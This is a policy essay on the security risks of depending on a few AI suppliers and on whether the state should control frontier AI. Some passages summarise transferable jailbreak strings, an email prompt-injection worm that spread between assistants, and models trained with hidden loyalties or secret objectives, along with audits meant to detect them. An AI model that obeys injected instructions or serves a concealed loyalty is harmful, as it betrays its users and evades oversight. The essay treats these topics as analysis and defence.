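Even if competition keeps prices low, it may be unsafe for hospitals, banks and armies to depend on the same few AI models. People who raise this worry are usually thinking of either computer security or national security. Computer security specialists try to keep systems working and data private during attacks, so they look for flaws that many systems share and for single points of failure, the parts whose loss stops everything else. National security specialists try to protect a state from its enemies, so they also consider military advantage and espionage. These aims can conflict. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular program normally tells its maker, who repairs it, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign computers.

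### The 2003 report on Microsoft

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known computer-security case against concentration. It argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly was dangerous in itself, because almost every personal computer ran Windows and therefore had the same weaknesses. Bruce Schneier, one of its seven authors, now wants the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail.

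Security experts described two ways an attack can harm a whole society. It can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that control flights, or it can spread from machine to machine, which they called cascade failure. A country can identify its few unique targets and assign experts to protect them, but it cannot do that for millions of home and office computers. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across networks in January 2003, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many owners had never installed the fix. Spare machines don't help against such a worm if they run the same software, because it infects them too.

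Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications that rivals needed to make compatible products. They also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They saw little use in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because each would still be a monopoly. Similarly, a hospital that relied on Google's Gemini would still depend on it if a court made Google sell its cloud business.

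Limiting each AI system to half of hospitals changes how failures are distributed more than how many occur. Suppose each of two systems has a 5 per cent chance of failing disastrously in a given year. If every hospital uses the same one, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them go down together. If half use each system and the failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.25 per cent, but there is a 9.5 per cent chance that exactly half of the hospitals go down. The average number of hospitals that go down is the same in both cases, but the second is much better because working hospitals can take patients from those that are down.

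Other computer scientists disagreed with the 2003 argument. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought the usual fear of shared software "oversimplifies and misleads". (This is Fred Schneider, not Bruce Schneier.) They recommended keeping one system but varying its copies automatically. Modern operating systems do something like this when they shuffle where programs sit in each computer's memory, so that an attack written for one machine may fail on the next. Bruce Schneier's own view had also softened. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that one expertly guarded system can be safer than two, that two are hardly more diverse than one, and that protecting existing systems matters more than adding variety.

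### Many services, few models

A bank's fraud checker, a hospital's note-taker and a law firm's research tool may all run on the same version of Claude. One flaw in the model could affect all three, even though they look like separate services.

Hosted AI models are easier to repair than Windows was. Windows ran as millions of separate copies, each of which needed its own repair, whereas Anthropic runs Claude in data centres and can change it for every customer on the same day. A hosted model is therefore closer to the flight-control computer, which Geer and colleagues thought was the sort of target a country could guard. But all its customers can also lose access to it at once, as Fable 5's did in June. Open-weight models are more like Windows, because nobody can make the people who downloaded one install a safer version. Those who value open models as a source of competition should count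 slower repairs as a drawback.

Buying from several labs helps only if their models fail in different ways, and there is decent evidence that they often don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would have matched about a third of the time by chance. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a customer who buys the two best models as a precaution may get less protection than expected.

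Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter (who now chairs OpenAI's safety committee) and colleagues found strings of odd characters that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models whose workings they could not see. The attack succeeded on about two-thirds of requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only about 2 per cent of requests to Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the gap between them shows that a supplier's own defences matter. The weakness behind the Fable restriction may be a recent example of an attack carrying over, if Anthropic was right that other models shared the weakness. Shared weaknesses would not be surprising, since the labs train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs.

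Suppose a company uses two models from different suppliers to check its code, and each misses 10 per cent of the flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of the flaws will get past both. But if the second model misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, 5 per cent will get through, and the company will get much less than the full benefit of paying for a second supplier.

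AI agents could also bring back cascade failure. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an experimental worm out of text. An e-mail with hidden instructions made an AI assistant copy those instructions into its own messages, which then infected the assistants that read them. The worm worked in tests with models from OpenAI and Google. The danger grows as companies let agents read and answer messages without a person checking.

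Market shares are therefore a poor measure of this risk. Five equal labs score 2,000 on the concentration index whether their models share every flaw or none. A regulator that wanted the protection of a 50 per cent limit would have to test rival models with the same attacks and count those that fail the same ones as a single supplier. It would also have to check where the models run, since a power cut can take down two unrelated models hosted in the same cloud.

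### Keeping dangerous models in few hands

Variety is useful in models that people depend on, but when a model is good at breaking into computers, each additional holder is another place from which somebody can steal or misuse it. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3 per cent with three holders and about 40 per cent with 50.

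Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations, including about a dozen named launch partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They used the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud company and did not receive its parameters, so the programme added about 50 places where someone could misuse Mythos but far fewer where someone could steal it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's argument that the industry needed time to prepare.

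Big software vendors, such as Microsoft and Apple, were the first to gain protection, along with anyone who installs their updates. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, thought it sensible to start with these vendors. Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. It also acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck, so the number of flaws found overstates the protection gained.

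Makers of less common software had to wait for access to Mythos. Schneier and Lie worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks, whose software looks little like the code Mythos was trained on. The model was probably worse at finding flaws in that software on its own, but an attacker who knew the field could supply the knowledge it lacked. Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have access too.

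On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations and admitted that the first group had included too few from power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to ration scarce help, but it favours large vendors over the maker of a heart pump with 50,000 users, even though a flaw could kill any of them. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools, at least a thousand times the roughly 200 included so far.

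The head start is also short. OpenAI announced its own restricted model within days, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after it began sharing Mythos. A hospital supplier that joined in June had already missed eight weeks of the head start. OpenAI took a similar approach in September when it released Astra broadly but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

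Outsiders had too little evidence to judge whether the restriction on Mythos was proportionate. Security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but Schneier and Lie point out that Anthropic did not publish how often Mythos raised false alarms about sound code. That rate matters because a tool that finds a thousand real flaws in a thousand warnings is far more dangerous than one that needs a million warnings to find them.

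Protections against theft do not prevent accidents inside a lab, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. A restricted release can also make customers more dependent on the company that controls access. Geer and colleagues had the same concern in 2003, when they warned that Microsoft might use security to justify locking in its users.

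### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In July, Anthropic told everyone at once that its researchers had used Mythos to attack two encryption methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a working system. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result, which only made an attack faster, took more expert work to verify.

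The next discoveries affected cryptography that people use, and Anthropic and OpenAI took them to the US government first. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted officials closely about what to disclose, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

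The public learned about the discovery in fragments. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week in which the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades, with the backing of eight technology companies, while officials also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that British officials confirmed the discovery was real, and that the head of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said the company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that two of the most common families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were at risk.

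There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for a while. A company can repair a browser in days, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and power stations takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusually good engineers and a head start, do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before then would help criminals more than defenders.

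Keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret is harder to defend. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a security and privacy specialist, fears that people who do not know what is broken will rush to replace everything, which is expensive and can itself take systems down. Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's position because the agency both protects American government systems and breaks foreign codes, so it may gain from a weakness that others have not yet fixed. Meanwhile, most academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a finding to everyone else, have stayed quiet.

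*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research. Sam Altman thinks the government is right to make these decisions.

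Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery, and two labs had already found weaknesses independently. The pause has delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese labs are working on the same problems, the pause may already have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. That is true in the long run, but a few months can still be valuable to banks replacing their encryption.

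### The national-security case for public AI

In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argued that national security required the government to have its own AI. *The National Security Case for Public AI* proposed publicly owned cloud computing, data and models, and utility-style regulation of private AI companies. The group worried that a government with a single supplier could lose a vital service by accident, or because the supplier's owner disliked the government's policy. One of its examples was Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. The group also thought that officials would judge contractors' offers better if they had their own AI experts.

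Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI infrastructure business, replied point by point in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Besides raising doubts about staffing, he objected that the plan ignored decades of successful partnership between the national laboratories and private companies. He also noted that much of the software behind AI is already open to everyone, including the government. An agency can use a tool such as PyTorch, which many labs use to train their models, without building its own version.

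He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since become a partial example, although the company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. So the danger Vanderbilt described is real, but it is smaller when the government has other suppliers.

The two sides also disagreed about the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. Lockwood replied that airlines without CrowdStrike avoided the problem, which supports having several suppliers but not necessarily a public one. He added that CrowdStrike could do so much damage because Microsoft had opened the core of Windows to competing security companies. This complicates the 2003 report's main remedy, which was to open Microsoft's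 products to rivals, because such access can reduce dependence on one company and still create a new way for systems to fail.

A public model would reduce the government's exposure if it were one supplier among several, but if every agency had to use it, it would become the single point of failure that Vanderbilt wanted to avoid.

### Which claims rest on security expertise

Lockwood knows how public laboratories buy and run large computers, and his objections on that subject deserve weight, more so than his view that the AI industry is fiercely competitive. He says he is not an expert in AI or policy, and he offers as evidence of competition that many of the industry's employees work more than 60 hours a week, which they could also do if the industry had only three firms.

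The same care is necessary with Bruce Schneier, who is known for his work on cryptography and computer security but also writes about many other subjects. The claims below all come from works he co-wrote.

| Claim | Field | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| One attack can disable many systems that run the same software (Geer and colleagues) | Computer security | Past outbreaks and controlled experiments |
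| Mythos is weaker on unfamiliar software unless an expert guides it (Schneier and Lie) | Computer security | Trials with specialists in medical devices or industrial controls |
| Selling AI may never be profitable (Schneier and Sanders) | Economics | Company accounts |
| A profit-making company should not decide alone how to release such a model (Schneier and Lie) | Politics | No experiment, since people disagree about who should decide |

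Security expertise adds weight to a claim if the claim would be less convincing coming from a competent person outside the field. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the agency's advice surprising because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. His opinion carries more weight than an outsider's here because he has spent decades watching people break new algorithms and knows how much a short record should worry us. That experience gives him no advantage in judging whether OpenAI can make money.

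Even within their own field, experts sometimes repeat claims they cannot prove. Soghoian notes that Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. (Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could yet carry it out.) Schneier can judge better than most people whether such a rumour is plausible, but readers still have to trust a source they cannot identify. Experts also guess, as when Geer and colleagues suggested that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems. They reached that range by roughly squaring estimates that Microsoft's systems contained four to six times as much code, not by counting flaws.

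The trade association that sponsored and published the 2003 report also had an interest in its conclusions. Its members included AOL, Sun and Oracle, according to *CCIA Microsoft report*, and all three competed with Microsoft. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the authors may have undermined their independence by working with the association. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client, so there was commercial pressure on both sides. The sponsorship is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't change how Slammer spread.

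Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise failing AI companies depends mostly on their views about costs, prices and democratic control. Security expertise supports some related demands, such as independent audits and wider access for researchers, but a law could impose these on private firms without nationalising them. The earlier work also provides an argument against the plan, because ending duplicate training runs to save money would leave the country with fewer independently built models. A public laboratory could have separate teams build two different models, so that one might still work if the other failed, but this would reduce the saving.

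## Does state control check private power or add to it?

Ending duplicate training runs would save the most if the country had only one laboratory. Some people have proposed a single laboratory for security reasons instead. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

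A single government-led project would end private firms' control of the most capable models. It would also put those models under the same leader as the army and the police.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected demonstrations of AI to alarm Washington in about 2026 or 2027. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government could hire the labs as it hires Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies, instead of owning them.

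The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the cryptographic discoveries in December raised the alarm roughly on schedule, but the project has not followed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, published in May 2026, Dubach counted eight forecasts about technology and infrastructure that had come true and eight others that had failed, including the merger, the trillions from Congress and a coalition of democracies. That verdict is a little early, since the deadline is still up to two years away. Dubach also counted tighter export controls as a failure, but Washington has since restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

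Still, a merger by the end of 2028 looks unlikely. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who would expect payment, and in November Ackerman was still trying to persuade the American left to support nationalisation. Soft nationalisation has arguably begun, though, and Aschenbrenner's prediction of "some form of government AGI project" is vague enough that he could eventually count it as correct.

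### One project or several

Aschenbrenner believes only the government can keep Chinese spies out, maintain America's lead and provide "a sane chain of command". Four other works examine the same idea with more skepticism.

- Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation in Oxford, compares one project with several. It finds the answer very unclear but guesses that one would be worse.
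- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival countries to sabotage any attempt to monopolise superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.
- Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence and argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating.
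- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

| | Racing | Theft of models | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Pooled effort wins a lead that leaves time for safety | Only the state can stop Chinese espionage | Constitutional government is safer than company boards |
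| Forethought | Less between Western labs, perhaps more with China | Harder to steal from, but a more tempting target | Much greater, and the main reason against |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Invites sabotage and escalation | Spies and insiders remain a threat | One state might dominate all others |
| Katzke and Futerman | Risks war and loss of control over the AI | Theft would erase the lead, and perfect security might provoke an attack | Whoever runs the project could end democracy at home |
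| Belfield | A clear allied lead reduces the pressure to hurry | Safer than companies, less safe than a purely national project | Falls "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but allies have a voice |

Pooling chips would help in the race with China at first. If four equal labs combined all their training chips, they could make their largest training run four times as big. At the 3.1-fold yearly growth in spending that Korinek and Vipra cite, a lab would otherwise need about 15 months to grow that much. The merger could provide this gain only once, and China could respond by pooling its own chips. Forethought adds that a project created to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead.

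Whether the two countries could agree to hold back depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example (correcting a slip in the printed table), each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals p + 1. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one in nine.

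That result is encouraging, but the numbers are invented. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever the other did. So the disagreement is about how good it would be to win. A government that expects to control its superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else will not see a trust dilemma.

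An agreement would also need inspection. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Inspectors could find a large data centre without knowing what it was training. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If it is not, an American crash programme to get there first might start a race.

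Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with attacks as well as a race of their own. Satellites could spot a vast computing site in the desert. A rival could bribe insiders to corrupt the training data, then use software to attack the cooling or power systems, and as a last resort fire missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Much of this applies to private labs too, since a Chinese general who feared superintelligence would have the same reason to sabotage Anthropic. The risk of attack is therefore a better argument against seeking dominance than against public ownership, though a single official project would make America's intentions plainer and give attackers one target instead of several.

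The case for a government project is strongest on preventing theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

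Better security would be unpleasant and slow. Staff would work in windowless rooms without their phones, tell investigators about their debts and sex lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Many could not work there because a large share of the top researchers are Chinese nationals. Even the Manhattan Project had a leak, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

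However, Forethought thinks a government could provide strong security to several labs, or require it of them, without merging them, though it admits it is no expert on the matter. This seems plausible, since American defence contractors already do secret work at separate sites. If Forethought is right, the risk of theft is a reason for strict security rules but only a weak reason for a monopoly.

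Belfield, who advocates a government-led project, ranks a private, a national and an allied project from 1 (best) to 3 on seven properties, including safety, security and legitimacy. The allied project's ranks add up to 10, and those of the other two add up to 16 each. The national project ranks first only on security. It ranks last on peacefulness and on preventing misuse by its controllers, so on those two points Belfield prefers private companies to a single state.

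Allies would restrain an American president less than that ranking suggests. In Belfield's plan, the US government would probably make the final decisions, and American agencies would guard the computers, which would be on American soil. Allies could object or leave, but a country that left could not take the model with it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has since explored broader arrangements through which governments might develop AGI together, though it describes most of the work as unfinished.

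### Why rulers need willing helpers

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States already has safeguards against concentrated power. Its armed forces could seize the country, but courts, laws, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries. He contrasts this record with OpenAI's special governance structure, which he says collapsed the first time it was tested.

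This comparison is fair today, but it depends on people who can refuse orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to the parliament held back from using force. Within about three hours of the declaration, legislators had climbed the fences and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought publication, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could remove this restraint. Today, anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs soldiers, police, officials and engineers, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would need only the systems and a few people to direct them.

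The leader could get such obedience by openly training the systems to follow the head of the organisation, or by giving them a hidden loyalty so that they behave normally until it is time to act. A small group could also keep the best models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

Secrecy also becomes easier when fewer people know about a plot. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody talks is about one in 23,000 with 1,000 participants and about 90 per cent with ten.

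The head of an AI company, like a president, could make an AI model secretly loyal to them. A chief executive whose models wrote most of the company's code might do this with the help of very few employees, or none. If the armed forces and ministries then adopted that model, the executive would have influence inside institutions that no company controls. A model that helped to train its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

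A president who used AI to seize power could act openly at first. Presidents already command the armed forces, can claim emergency powers and can order soldiers and officials replaced with AI for respectable reasons such as cost. Every step before the last might be legal. Amodei's worry about an automated drone army obeying an illegal order is an example of this risk.

Aschenbrenner sees only half of this danger. In a footnote to the chapter, he warns that an AI firm's chief executive could overthrow the government without employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work. A president could likewise seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants if AI had replaced them. State control would guard against a coup by the executive, perhaps very effectively, but it would also make one by the president easier.

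Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the theory is untested. An army of machines would need far more drones and robots than any country has now, and plotters would have to trust models that even their makers struggle to control. But a government could be safe at one stage of automation and in danger at the next without any single decision causing the change. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should, like a good soldier, put constitutional principles above its operator's instructions. That would help only if someone other than the operator could confirm that the system obeyed those principles.

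### Testing the safeguards

Supporters of a single project reply that its designers can build in safeguards. The history of nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies is the best available test of that claim, because both combine great power with secrecy.

An American missile crew needs two officers to launch, but the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Gibbons compares the president's power with that of a single chief executive to release a dangerous model, and notes that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. American practice divides authority only among those who carry out the order, so automating their work would remove that division.

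Technology could divide control of AI again. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had each approved it cryptographically. If Congress, a court and an allied government were among those parties, the president could not start a run alone. But the chips that run finished models would need the same restriction, because someone plotting to seize power would use a finished model.

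Franklin Roosevelt's administration hid the Manhattan Project from almost all of Congress and even from Vice President Harry Truman. To avoid repeating this secrecy, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of a government AI project. Congress gained much stronger formal oversight of atomic energy after the war. In 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a joint committee that the commission had to keep fully informed.

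Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusual power and information, but it came to champion the atomic programme. The Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that they were safe, and Congress began compensating those harmed by the fallout only in 1990. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress gave regulation to a separate agency in 1974. Informed legislators are evidently not enough to check a project if they want it to succeed as much as its managers do.

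For thirty years after 1945, three telegraph companies gave American intelligence copies of international telegrams. A Senate investigation exposed this in 1975, and Congress then set up permanent oversight committees and a secret court to approve surveillance. From 2006 that court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it.

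Oversight of the intelligence agencies did eventually work, which is not true in most countries. But it took thirty years in one case and nine in the other, and both times someone had to reveal the secret first. Such delays may be tolerable when the issue is phone records, but a government that had already used AI to escape elections would not have to accept a ruling that came later.

Private companies can shorten the delay when they are willing to go to court. Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon in under six months. The company knew what the government had done and could afford lawyers. An employee inside a single state project who had the same objection could only complain to superiors, resign or break the law.

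An auditor would need to find loyalties that somebody had deliberately hidden in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This suggests that audits can work, but that auditors of a classified system would need more access than conversation alone. The test was easier than the real task because nobody was obstructing the auditors.

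When there are several suppliers, each has rivals with staff who can recognise its misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Forethought considers this a sturdier safeguard than rules inside one project, because managers can drop a rule more easily than they can get rid of competitors. Forethought would also limit how far ahead the leading lab can get, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Such sales would give spies more places to steal a model from.

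However, a government can still get what it wants when there are several suppliers. All three telegraph companies cooperated, and OpenAI was quick to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic would not. Competition makes it more likely that somebody will object and be heard, but a president with several labs to choose from needs only one to agree.

Safeguards work best when the people who build, use and inspect the models answer to different authorities. A government that tests private models and can block their release adds a check on the companies. If it also builds the models and keeps them for itself, it takes over the power it was supposed to restrain, and the inspectors work for the same president as the builders and users.

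### Whom the public trusts

Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI, so opinion polls do not settle which should have control. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The difference is too small to mean much, and the two questions measure different things. People who doubt that officials can regulate AI competently do not necessarily fear a dictatorship.

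In a 2025 Pew survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, and the figures might well reverse under a Democrat. Anyone designing a permanent national AI project should take this into account, because its supporters will eventually see their political opponents in charge of it.

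Americans also seem uneasy about giving one person too much power. Gibbons cites polling in which most were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that they would want divided control of an equally dangerous AI, although the pollsters did not ask about AI. These surveys are of limited use for decisions now because no pollster asked people to choose between a single government project and inspected private labs.

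### Evidence that would favour each arrangement

The case for public control would be much stronger if foreign spies kept stealing models from private labs that already had government help with security, and a government site could keep the spies out. It would also be stronger if one company got a year or more ahead of the rest. Power would then be concentrated anyway, and voters could at least remove an elected government, provided that its soldiers and officials were still people rather than AI systems.

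The case for private control would be stronger if officials repeatedly used their powers over AI to punish critics, or ignored the courts when they lost. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is some evidence of this, though the government's response to the final rulings will be more informative. If tests could not detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, that would also count against a single project, because no independent lab would be left to build a system for comparison.

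A mixture of private labs and public inspection can work only if the labs stay close to one another in ability, are secure enough to withstand foreign governments, and give inspectors access to parameters and training data. On present evidence this appears to be the best option, mainly because rivals are still only months apart and courts have shown that they can rule against the government. The weakest part of the case is security, which outsiders can see very little of.

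It is easier to test whether audits can detect hidden loyalties in AI models. One team could train a model to be secretly loyal to someone and hide this as well as it could. Inspectors from Congress, a rival lab and an allied government could then each try to find the loyalty. If they usually succeeded, even a large public AI project would be less worrying. If they usually failed, governments would have good reason to keep humans, rather than AI, in any job where refusing an order might stop a coup.
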